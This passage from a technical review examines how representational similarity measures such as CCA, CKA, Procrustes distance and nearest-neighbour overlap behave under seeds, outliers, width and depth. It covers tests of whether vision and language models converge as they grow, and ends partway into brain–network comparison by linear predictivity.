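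The seed also matters in language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, though smaller models never completed the last phase. If a similarity measure shows no difference between two such models, it may be failing to detect a difference that exists.

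### Why Procrustes distance falls between CCA and CKA

The three measures treat weak directions differently. To see by how much, suppose a layer has four perpendicular directions with singular values 10, 3, 3 and 3. Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the three weak directions hold 21% of the variance. Now suppose their singular values shrink tenfold, to 0.3 each.

- The CCA distance is 0, because CCA ignores stretching.
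- The CKA distance, one minus the score, is 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The squared Procrustes distance, with both matrices scaled to norm one, is 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2.

CKA barely changes because it depends on $\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ are the singular values of $X^\top Y$, while Procrustes distance depends on $\sum_i s_i$ (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026). Squaring makes the largest directions dominate, and for a similar reason a few inputs with extreme activations can dominate a CKA score. The same work shows that the CKA between two representations can be close to zero even when a linear map predicts one perfectly from the other. High CKA does, however, guarantee high Procrustes similarity.

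Ding and colleagues suggest that the way each measure weights directions explains their first two results. Changing the seed adds noise mainly to unimportant directions, which CCA weights as heavily as any other. CKA gives little weight to the small and medium-sized directions that are removed when components are deleted.

Ignoring the size of a direction is sometimes right, though. Rescaling each unit separately leaves the network's output the same if the next layer's weights compensate, so by the standard of specificity a measure's score should not change. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested this kind of rescaling on synthetic data and found that CCA gave a score of 1 up to rounding error, as theory predicts for both CCA and PWCCA. SVCCA, with its variance cutoff, gave 0.97 to 0.99. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance both change under this rescaling.

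### Speech models

The most direct recent challenge to the preference for CKA comes from research on speech. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) compared the measures on six models, a smaller and a larger version each of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec, all pretrained on speech recordings without transcripts. Pasad wanted to find out which layers contain information about speech sounds, words and meanings, so each comparison was between a layer and a set of labels instead of between two networks. For speech sounds, the label matrix had one row per segment of speech and 39 columns, with a 1 in the column for the correct sound and 0 elsewhere. Pasad also computed mutual information (how much an activation's group reveals about its label) and the accuracy of a linear classifier.

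CKA's trends across layers often differed from those of CCA, mutual information or both. In the smaller data2vec model, all the CCA variants showed two peaks in information about speech sounds, in broad agreement with the linear classifier. CKA, Procrustes distance and mutual information showed a single peak at layer 4, followed by a steady decline. The later layers therefore appear rich in this information under CCA but not under CKA. The choice of measure did not change the conclusion in other cases, such as for words in the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model, where all the measures followed similar trends.

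CKA scores were also low, never above 0.4 for sounds and words or 0.2 for meanings, which makes differences between layers hard to interpret. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, too, CKA changed the order of the trained models more than any other measure did. Procrustes distance did no better in Pasad's study, where its similarity scores for word meanings were near zero in every layer and some of the distances exceeded the theoretical maximum of 2. Pasad attributes this to numerical instability or a mismatch between the representations, so those scores are weak evidence about the models.

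To decide between the measures, Pasad trained small prediction models on individual layers for four tasks: recognising speech sounds, transcribing speech, and two kinds of spoken-command classification. Layers with higher PWCCA scores generally did better on the tasks, and PWCCA and the linear classifier tracked performance better than CKA and mutual information. In a related analysis of ten combinations of task and model, the CCA score for word identity had a mean rank correlation of 0.90 with task performance. Pasad recommends PWCCA as the most reliable of the measures. However, CKA did well on the smaller HuBERT model, and PWCCA scores for speech sounds were a poor guide to the performance of the data2vec models, so the tasks don't settle the disagreement over the smaller data2vec model.

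Pasad's ranking of the measures is nearly the reverse of the one from the image networks, although both studies used an outside criterion. This is probably because they tested for different things. A measure that uses the relative sizes of directions is better for finding the matching layer in another network, because those sizes are fairly consistent between seeds and differ between layers. Size matters much less for whether a layer contains the information a task needs, because a model trained on that layer can amplify a weak direction. The amount of data also matters. Pasad had at least 7,000 segments for each comparison, and the layers had at most 1,024 units. With only 500 segments and no held-out data, CCA would have given every layer a perfect score.

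## How a few inputs can decide a CKA score

CKA matches layers across seeds well because it gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. A direction can have a large variance because all the inputs spread out along it, or because a handful of inputs lie very far from the rest. In the second case, those few inputs can decide the score. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this effect can be. Its results greatly reduced confidence in CKA, and studies from 2026 still cite them when adjusting the measure or limiting the conclusions drawn from it.

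### Moving some of the inputs

Davari and colleagues analysed a change they call subset translation. Copy a representation, choose some of the inputs, and move them all the same distance in the same direction in the copy, leaving the other inputs where they were. They proved that as the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

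Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs that moved, $m$ is their mean activation in the original, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the activation vectors. $D$ is an effective number of dimensions, which equals $p$ if all $p$ directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. The formula does not depend on the direction of the move, so CKA falls even if the move is perpendicular to all the weights of the next layer and therefore has no effect on the rest of the network.

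One experiment used 10,000 points sampled from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. As one cube was moved away from the other, CKA between the original and shifted points soon dropped below 0.2, even though every point kept its position relative to the others in its cube and the cubes remained separate. This happened with both the linear kernel and a Gaussian kernel as wide as the median distance between points. CKA with a Gaussian kernel a fifth as wide was unaffected, but that narrower kernel did worse than the wider ones at matching layers in image networks.

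They also tested a real image network trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded the representations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output, then moved those of one whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier labelled more than 90% of the images correctly before and after the move. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to move much farther.

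A CKA map is a grid of the CKA scores for every pair of layers in a network. In one experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network further to produce a CKA map they had chosen while keeping its original outputs.

| Target for the CKA map | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
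| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

They could even make the map resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin with a similar loss of accuracy. The training goals did not specify how to change the map, but a plot of the last hidden layer of the network with all layers made similar showed that training had used subset translation, moving a group of images from one class far away from everything else.

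These experiments show that networks with similar accuracy can have almost any CKA scores. The retrained networks did have different activations, so the experiments don't show that the scores were wrong. Davari and colleagues say they did not intend to cast doubt on CKA or on earlier work that used it, and that many applications may never run into the problematic changes. They advise caution especially when nobody knows how a model was trained.

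### One moved input among a thousand

A simple case shows where the effect comes from. Suppose a representation $X$ has $n=1{,}000$ inputs and $p=100$ uncorrelated features with equal variance, scaled so that $X^\top X=nI$. The average squared length of an input's activation vector is then $p$. Suppose input $i$ has exactly this squared length, which gives it average leverage (average influence on the directions of $X$). We then copy the representation and move only this input in the copy.

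1. Let $Y$ be the copy after the input has moved a distance $c$ along a unit vector $v$. With the columns centered again, $Y=X+c\,uv^\top$, where $u$ is a vector with 0.999 in position $i$ and $-0.001$ everywhere else.
2. As $c$ grows, the second term swamps the first, and the table of inner products $YY^\top$ approaches $c^2uu^\top$. This table separates input $i$ from the other 999 and contains almost nothing else.
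3. CKA is the cosine between the two tables. Since $\|XX^\top\|_F=n\sqrt p$ and $\|u\|^2=1-1/n$, it tends to
$$\frac{\|X^\top u\|^2}{n\sqrt p\,\|u\|^2}=\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{(n-1)\sqrt p}=\frac{\sqrt p}{n-1}=\frac{10}{999}\approx0.01.$$

This agrees with the general formula for $\rho=1/1000$ and $D=100$. The input has to move a long way to lower CKA substantially. If it moves at right angles to its original position, CKA is 0.86 at five times the typical distance between inputs, 0.44 at ten times and 0.13 at twenty. The distance needed for one input to lower CKA by a given amount grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

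The same move has very different effects on the other measures:

| Measure | Value as the input moves ever farther away |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.01 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance with Pearson | about 0 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, both matrices scaled to norm one | 1.94, where 2 is the maximum |
| SVCCA, 99% cutoff | about 0.3 |
| Mean CCA | at least 0.99 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance with Spearman | about 0.99 or higher |

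Mean CCA barely changes because the move affects only one direction. For any weight vector $a$ perpendicular to $v$, $Ya=Xa$, so 99 of the 100 canonical correlations are exactly 1. This holds however many inputs move, so mean CCA would still be at least 0.99 if all 1,000 had moved by different amounts along $v$.

RSA with Spearman correlation is stable for a different reason. The moved input belongs to 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so only 0.2% of the distances change, and using ranks limits how much each can affect the score. Pearson correlation has no such limit, and the same 0.2% of distances lower the score to about 0. Procrustes distance also fails here, although Davari and colleagues suggest it as a useful addition to CKA. SVCCA fails because the outlier eventually accounts for over 99% of the variance in the copy, and its variance cutoff then removes every other direction.

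Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, ran a similar test on 1,000 synthetic points and on 10,000 activations from an image model, displacing 2% of the inputs in random directions. On both data sets, CKA fell to nearly zero as the displacement grew, while SVCCA and PWCCA declined less. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap also fell to nearly zero, surprisingly for a local measure, because they chose neighbours by inner product instead of distance. Inputs with very large activations therefore became neighbours of inputs throughout the data set.

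Soares and colleagues' own measure is the share of triplets for which both representations agree on whether A is closer to B than to C. It stayed at about 0.94 on the synthetic points because about 94% of the triplets ($0.98^3\approx0.94$) contain no displaced input. Soares and colleagues assume that a good measure should score near 1 when 98% of the inputs are unchanged, which is reasonable if every input matters equally, but may not be if the other 2% matter more.

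Outliers can also raise a CKA score. If two otherwise unrelated representations place the same input very far from the rest, both tables approach a multiple of $uu^\top$, and CKA approaches 1.

### Block structure in large networks

Shared outliers explain a well-known pattern in image networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed CKA maps for ResNets, image networks with shortcut connections that let activations skip some layers. In very wide or very deep ResNets, the maps contained a large bright square, meaning that many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations according to CKA. Nguyen and colleagues called this the block structure. It also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it seemed to depend on a network's size relative to its training set.

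They first interpreted the blocks as a sign that networks with excess capacity were passing the same information through many layers. In each layer of a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance, and this component was nearly the same throughout the block. When one component explains nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA is the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Removing the first component almost erased the blocks. Some of the layers could also be deleted with little loss of accuracy, which supported the interpretation without relying on CKA.

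Networks trained from different seeds all had blocks, but the representations inside the blocks were very different from one network to the next. This was hard to explain, because if the shared component contained something important about the images, we would expect every network to learn the same one.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block structure to a few images by checking which ones had the largest values on the first component. These images had values orders of magnitude above the median, and they were the same images throughout the block. In one network they all had blue backgrounds. In another with the same architecture but a different seed, they had white backgrounds. The first network responded even more strongly to a plain image in the blue background colour than to the original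 image, but much less to a plain white image.

They then recomputed CKA without these dominant images. Leaving out the top 10% removed the blocks in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out the top 1% was enough. The networks were the same, so the change in the maps came entirely from the choice of inputs. Other kernels gave fainter blocks, which also vanished without the dominant images. Both studies used a debiased estimator of CKA, so small-sample bias did not cause the blocks.

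The bright square in the maps therefore showed that many layers place a small group of images far from the others, in the same direction, not that they represent images in general in the same way. Different networks had different dominant images, which explains the low similarity between seeds. The earlier idea that these layers are partly redundant still has some support from the deletion experiment, which did not depend on CKA.

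Nguyen and colleagues also showed that networks do not need the blocks. During training, they penalised any layer whose first component explained more than 20% of its variance. This eliminated the block structure without reducing accuracy, and accuracy rose slightly on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks.

### Outliers in language models

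In language models, each row of a representation usually corresponds to a token, and some tokens have enormous activations. The most common case is a marker placed at the beginning of the text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the marker's activation vector can grow to thousands of times its earlier length in the middle layers. They proved that one sufficiently long row gives a representation a single dominant direction, and found that the middle layers came close to this extreme. When they removed the update that enlarges the marker's activations in Llama 3 8B, the variance stayed spread over more directions.

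They did not compute CKA, but the derivation above applies to any set of tokens that includes the marker. Two middle layers would then score close to 1, however they represent the words, because both place the marker far from all other tokens. The same problem affects cosine similarity. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging over all the tokens in a text gave a cosine of about 1.000 for practically any pair of words, including random ones, because one early token dominated the average. The study therefore excluded the first position.

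Outliers can also be columns, when a few units have unusually large activations. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of training one language model on another's internal activations, examined five models and found that the most active unit was on average 32 to 83 times as active as the median unit. Two models from the same family shared 93% of their most active units, which could make them look similar under CKA even if their other units differed.

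Variance is more concentrated in some models than in others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where activations reached about 8,000. In Llama 3 8B, the largest activations were only 30 to 40, and explaining as much variance took hundreds of components. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large activations on the opening marker in nearly every layer of the same model, so the two studies probably recorded different tokens.

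### When a dominant direction matters

The main reply to these criticisms is that a direction may have a large variance for a good reason. Kornblith and colleagues found that these are the directions that networks trained from different seeds mostly share. With the dominant images in the block structure, too, the networks were responding to a real property of the data rather than to noise.

There is now considerable evidence that outliers in language models have a function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that units with extreme activations in the last layer help models predict frequent words. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that leaving out the opening marker makes every Gemma model tested worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether the outliers were a side effect of one set of activations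 serving too many purposes by giving small language models a separate, protected channel for their answers. The models developed the same outlier in the new channel.

This evidence counters the criticism that CKA responds to something meaningless, but it doesn't justify the usual interpretation of a high score. The activations on the opening marker are much the same whatever the text is about, so even if they are essential to the model, they may reveal nothing about whether two models represent the meaning of a sentence in the same way. CKA's sensitivity to them is a fault when studying that question, but desirable when studying whether two models have the same large-scale geometry, including their outliers.

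The opposite problem arises when two networks compute the same function with different geometry. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplicating units can be enough to push the CKA between such networks towards zero. In this case, the large direction reflects only how many copies of a unit there are.

Recent studies deal with this in different ways. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses linear CKA only to describe global geometry and warns against treating it as a direct test of whether two models can do the same tasks. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares a language model's activations on clean and altered text, removes the five units with the most variance before computing CKA. *LastOPD* computes its CKA maps both with all units and without the most active 1%. There is no agreed number of units to remove, so the cutoff is another setting that can affect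 the result. Computing CKA with and without the outliers at least shows how much the score depends on them.

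## Whether vision and language models converge as they grow

An image model that has never seen text can be compared with a language model that has never seen an image by showing the first photographs and the second their captions, then comparing the two sets of representations with each photograph matched to its caption. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues reported that the match improves as the models become more capable. Later work found that the size of the models alone can produce part of such an improvement. With CKA as the similarity measure, size accounts for most of the trend, but with nearest-neighbour overlap it accounts for almost none.

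### The hypothesis and the original evidence

Huh and colleagues treat images and captions as different projections of one underlying reality. They propose that as models grow, those trained on either kind of data approach the same statistical description of that reality. Their main reasons are that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that larger models are more likely to find the best of them.

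They also derive an exact version for an idealised world, in which events are discrete and both images and text record every event without loss. Some models learn by telling observations that occur close together from random pairs. In such a world, these models end up with inner products of the form

$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that events $a$ and $b$ occur close together. The right-hand side is the same for images and text, apart from the constant, which centering removes. The linear CKA between two such models would therefore be 1. So the theory predicts agreement in the whole geometry, which is more than the main experiment tested.

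That experiment used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families of 2022 and 2023, and the vision models were image Transformers of various sizes. Huh and colleagues truncated the most extreme activations because Transformers tend to develop outliers. They then computed nearest-neighbour overlap with $k=10$ for every pair of layers and kept the highest score for each pair of models. Overlap with the vision models increased roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text. The highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

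In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić write that rising CKA scores had been interpreted as evidence of convergence, and they cite the original study by Huh and colleagues for this. But Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same modality, so they based their main claim on another measure. They also tried a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models, and the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours from all 1,024.

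### How width raises the score of unrelated models

Suppose the representations $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ inputs and $d$ units, and every entry is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The two representations are unrelated, but their linear CKA need not be near 0. Linear CKA is the cosine between the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and we can estimate it in four steps.

1. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input with itself. It is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is about $d$ in both tables.
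2. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products of unrelated numbers. It has mean 0 and variance $d$.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. The $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $d^2$ each. The off-diagonal products are positive as often as negative and nearly cancel, so the total is about $nd^2$.
4. The squared length of each table is about $nd^2+n(n-1)d$. Dividing gives

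$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n(n-1)d}=\frac{d}{d+n-1}.$$

With $d=4096$ and $n=1024$, two unrelated representations score 0.80. (Centering changes this by less than 0.001.) If the widths are $p$ and $q$, the same steps give

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n-1}\cdot\frac{q}{q+n-1}}.$$

A vision model with 768 units would then score 0.46 against an unrelated language model with 1,024 units, and 0.62 against one with 8,192. More capable language models are usually wider, so raw CKA can rise with capability even if the models' representations are all unrelated.

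Width also inflates the score when the representations are related. Gröger and colleagues analyse a case in which each unit in $X$ has correlation $\rho$ with its counterpart in $Y$, so CKA would be $\rho^2$ with unlimited inputs. They prove that for any fixed number of inputs, the score tends to 1 as the width grows. Extending the steps above gives a score of about $(d+(n-1)\rho^2)/(d+n-1)$. For $\rho=0.5$ and the same $d$ and $n$, this is 0.85, compared with 0.25 for unlimited inputs and 0.80 for unrelated representations.

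Nearest-neighbour overlap does not have this problem. In unrelated representations, an input's two neighbour sets are independent random choices of $k$ out of $n-1$ inputs. On average they share $k^2/(n-1)$ members, and dividing by $k$ gives a chance level of

$$\frac{k}{n-1},$$

which is 0.0098 for $k=10$ and $n=1024$ at any width. The highest score in the original study was about 16 times this.

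The CKA figure of 0.80 is close to a worst case because it assumes that all 4,096 directions have equal variance. When they don't, the effective number of dimensions replaces $d$ in the formula. If a few directions dominate and the effective number is 10, the chance level falls to 0.01. The size of the problem in real models therefore has to be measured, which Gröger and colleagues did for pairs of vision models from the same family that differed mainly in width. With the number of images fixed at 1,024, the score that unrelated pairings could reach rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

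The other measures have chance levels of their own:

| Measure | Score of unrelated representations |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | about $d/(d+n-1)$ if all directions have equal variance |
| Bias-corrected CKA | about 0, sometimes slightly negative |
| Procrustes similarity | rises with $d/n$ |
| Mean CCA | rises until $d$ reaches about $n$, then falls if the average counts the surplus directions |
| PWCCA | approaches 1 once $d$ reaches about $n$ |
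| SVCCA with a fixed number of components | hardly changes with width |
| RSA with Spearman correlation | about 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | $k/(n-1)$ |

### Bias-corrected CKA

In the derivation, the whole chance score comes from the diagonals. Every input is similar to itself in both representations, and CKA counts this as agreement. Bias-corrected CKA removes the diagonals. Let $K$ and $L$ be the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ with their diagonal entries set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of $n$ ones. The corrected measure of agreement is

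$$h(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(KL)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top KL\,\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two handle centering. The score is $h(K,L)/\sqrt{h(K,K)\,h(L,L)}$. This correction works for a single pair of layers, but it doesn't account for searching through many pairs and reporting the best.

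### How depth raises the best score

Nobody knows which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so studies often compare every pair of layers and keep the highest similarity score. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, and two with 32 and 40 have 1,280. The maximum of many scores tends to be high even when they all vary randomly around the same mean. For independent normal scores, the maximum of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the maximum of 1,000 is 3.2 above it.

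Adjacent layers in real models are similar, not independent, which reduces the effective number of attempts. Gröger and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require independence. If the chance scores have a common mean $\mu$ and their upper tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum over $M$ pairs is at most $\mu+3\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$. An upper bound doesn't show that inflation occurs, so they also simulated pairs of unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers each. The highest raw CKA score rose with the number of layers. Deeper models are usually wider, so the effects of depth and width add up.

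### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the chance level on the data being analyzed. The procedure for a single pair of layers is as follows.

1. Compute the score $s$ for the real pairing, in which each image goes with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each image goes with a random caption, and compute the score again. The shuffle destroys the correspondence between the representations but preserves the width, variances and outliers of each.
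3. Repeat step 2 many times with new shuffles. Gröger and colleagues used 200 to 500.
4. Sort all the scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold $c$.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

In the example with $\rho=0.5$, chance scores vary little, so the threshold is close to 0.80. The raw score of 0.85 becomes $0.05/0.20=0.25$, which is the true value. The formulas above give $\rho^2$ for any $\rho$ and any width. In simulations, calibrated CKA also closely matched bias-corrected CKA. Shuffling works for any measure with a known maximum, even if nobody has derived a correction for it.

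Reporting the best layer pair requires a different version of the calibration. In each repetition, the analyst draws one shuffle, applies it to every layer of the second model, computes the scores for all layer pairs and records the highest. The analyst then sets the threshold from these maxima and compares the real maximum with it. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between adjacent layers. With separate shuffles, the scores for different layer pairs would be more independent than they are in the real data, and the threshold would tend to be too high. Calibrating each layer pair first and then taking the maximum does not work, since the resulting scores still rose with depth in the simulations.

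If two representations are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so data with groups, such as several photographs of one building, would need shuffles that account for the groups.

### The test on 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images as before. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the language models' capability ranking and the best layer score, before and after calibration.

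| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Bias-corrected CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures cover only 48 of the pairs, those with the DINOv2 family of vision models, because shuffling is expensive for that measure.

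Raw linear CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap track capability about equally well, and their results differ only after calibration. Raw CKA's correlation of 0.86 does not necessarily contradict the very weak trend in the original study, because a correlation measures how consistently scores rise, not how much. Bias-corrected CKA has almost no width bias, but its correlation was still 0.65 until calibration also accounted for choosing the best layers, which suggests that width was only part of the problem.

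Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent convergence under CKA and similar measures largely disappears. It disappears entirely under bias-corrected CKA. Under linear CKA it only weakens, to a correlation of 0.45, which is still moderate but imprecise because the study had only 12 language models. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance under both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, so vision and language models do share some large-scale structure, but there is little evidence that more capable models share more of it.

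There is no independent test of how similar vision and language models really are. In the simulations, where the true similarity is known, increasing width and depth can raise the CKA score even when the representations are unrelated.

### Whether width brings real agreement

Wide models may also score higher because they really are more alike. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) assume that a representation is approximately a weighted sum of vectors, one for each attribute of the input, such as "dog" or "outdoors". The inner product of two inputs' representations then has three parts, which come from the attributes the inputs share, interference between different attributes whose vectors are not quite perpendicular, and noise.

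They also bound the interference. Suppose each input has at most $s$ attributes, each with weight at most $\Phi/\sqrt s$, and the inner product of any two attribute vectors is at most $\varepsilon$ in size. There are at most $s^2$ cross terms, each no larger than $\varepsilon\Phi^2/s$, so the interference is at most $s\,\varepsilon\,\Phi^2$. A wider layer has room for vectors that are closer to perpendicular, which lowers $\varepsilon$. The inner products between inputs' representations then depend more on the attributes the inputs share, which are the same for every model, and less on how each model arranges its vectors.

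In support, Bangachev and colleagues found that the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders were closer to perpendicular in wider models, but the models' raw embeddings of different inputs were not. They argue that this counts against an explanation based on random matrices, whose rows become closer to perpendicular as width grows, and that real representations have too much structure for it to apply.

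The calibration results count against most of this objection. Shuffling keeps all the structure within each model, so it does not assume random matrices, and the chance level of real vision models still rose with width. Raw embeddings are also not quite the right thing to examine, because they can share a large common component that keeps them far from perpendicular at any width, and CKA removes this component by centering. Most importantly, a real gain in agreement should remain after calibration. Less interference would make matching off-diagonal entries agree better for the true pairing but not for shuffled ones, so calibrated CKA should still rise with capability. After calibration, about half of the correlation remains for linear CKA and none remains for bias-corrected CKA.

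Reduced interference may therefore be real, but it can explain at most a small part of the CKA trend. Using more inputs would test this better, because with 100,000 inputs the chance level for $d=4096$ falls from 0.80 to 0.04, while any benefit from reduced interference would remain. When comparing real models, both groups used only about 1,000 inputs at a time.

The attribute model is more useful for explaining the trend in nearest-neighbour overlap, which chance cannot account for. Bangachev and colleagues compared all 435 pairs of 30 representations and found that alignment was higher in pairs whose less extensively trained model had more training data, whether text or images. They also found that language models and text-embedding models align more closely on common words than on rare ones. Both results fit the idea that more training data reduces noise, though the first is only a correlation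 among models that also differ in age and size.

### Shared neighbours without shared distances

After calibrating the similarity scores, Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how near they are. Their evidence on distances comes from CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the exact distances between close neighbours. Raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about 0 and, for most pairs of models, indistinguishable from chance.

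The attribute model predicts this pattern. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when interference and noise are small, two inputs that share enough attributes are close together in every model. How close they are depends on the weight each model gives to each attribute, which can vary.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues argue that the contrast between CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap confounds two differences. CKA is global and compares distances or inner products, while neighbour overlap is local and does not. To separate the two, they added a global measure that does not compare distances. For each representation they found the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length, and computed the share of links that two trees have in common. After calibration, this score also rose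 with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the same 204 pairs was 0.968.

They conclude that convergence is not confined to local neighbourhoods. However, the tree itself is partly local. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and at most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. Some of the agreement between the two measures is therefore automatic.

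Their results on distances are more informative. You et al. gave each shared link a weight that falls as its lengths in the two models diverge. A link whose lengths differ by 10% gets a weight of 0.39 under a moderate setting and almost zero under a strict one. The average local score fell to 39.2% of its original value under the moderate setting and 5.8% under the strict one, and the global score fell slightly further, to 34.9% and 5.5%. A stricter rule inevitably lowers the scores, but their rise with model size also flattened on both measures, which supports the claim that distances are not converging.

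### How fine the agreement is

With 1,024 images, an input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the data set and may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues made closer neighbours available by keeping the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searching much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and a language model from the OpenLLaMA family, overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million.

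With 15 million candidates, the chance level is below one in a million, so chance does not explain the result. Pairs of models of the same modality kept a stable overlap, so a larger collection does not automatically lower the score. The vision and language models seem to disagree about fine detail. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may find cars in the same pose, while a language model may find captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap remained stable as the collection grew.

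The trend towards greater agreement in more capable models was also much weaker with a million candidates than with 1,024, and even in the original setup it levelled off for more recent language models. Koepke and colleagues therefore doubt that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is local. In their view, it is the same broad agreement about categories that global measures detect.

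*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) supports this account with a different method. It groups the inputs into clusters and compares DINOv2 with two text-embedding models on two collections of captioned images. Alignment was much stronger between cluster centres than among the inputs within a cluster, and the first ten principal components captured most of the alignment. If even the weaker models separate the main categories, agreement at the cluster level could also explain why CKA was above chance for all 204 pairs but did not clearly rise with capability.

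## Which artificial network most resembles the brain

Vision scientists use trained image networks as models of the visual cortex. They choose among them by comparing the networks' activations with brain recordings, which usually produces a ranking. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) justified such rankings in *Brain-Score* by arguing that the networks that function most like the brain should contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. Researchers also use the rankings to infer what the cortex does. If networks trained to classify objects match it best, they take this as evidence that it is organised to classify objects. Changing the similarity measure can reorder the networks and therefore change a conclusion about the brain.

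### Predicting neurons from units

A comparison starts by presenting the same images to an animal or person and to a network. RSA and CKA can then compare the two representations directly, but the most common measure in this field is linear predictivity, which asks how well a layer predicts each neuron. If $X$ holds the recordings and $Y$ the layer's activations, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Split the images into a training set and a test set.
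2. On the training images, find the weights $B$ that minimise $\|X-YB\|_F^2+\lambda\|B\|_F^2$. Each column of $B$ predicts one neuron as a weighted sum of the layer's units, and the penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights.
3. On the test images, compute the share of the variance that the predictions explain, $R^2=1-\|X-YB\|_F^2/\|X\|_F^2$.
4. Repeat for every layer and keep the best score. Many studies also divide by the highest score that the noise in the recordings allows.

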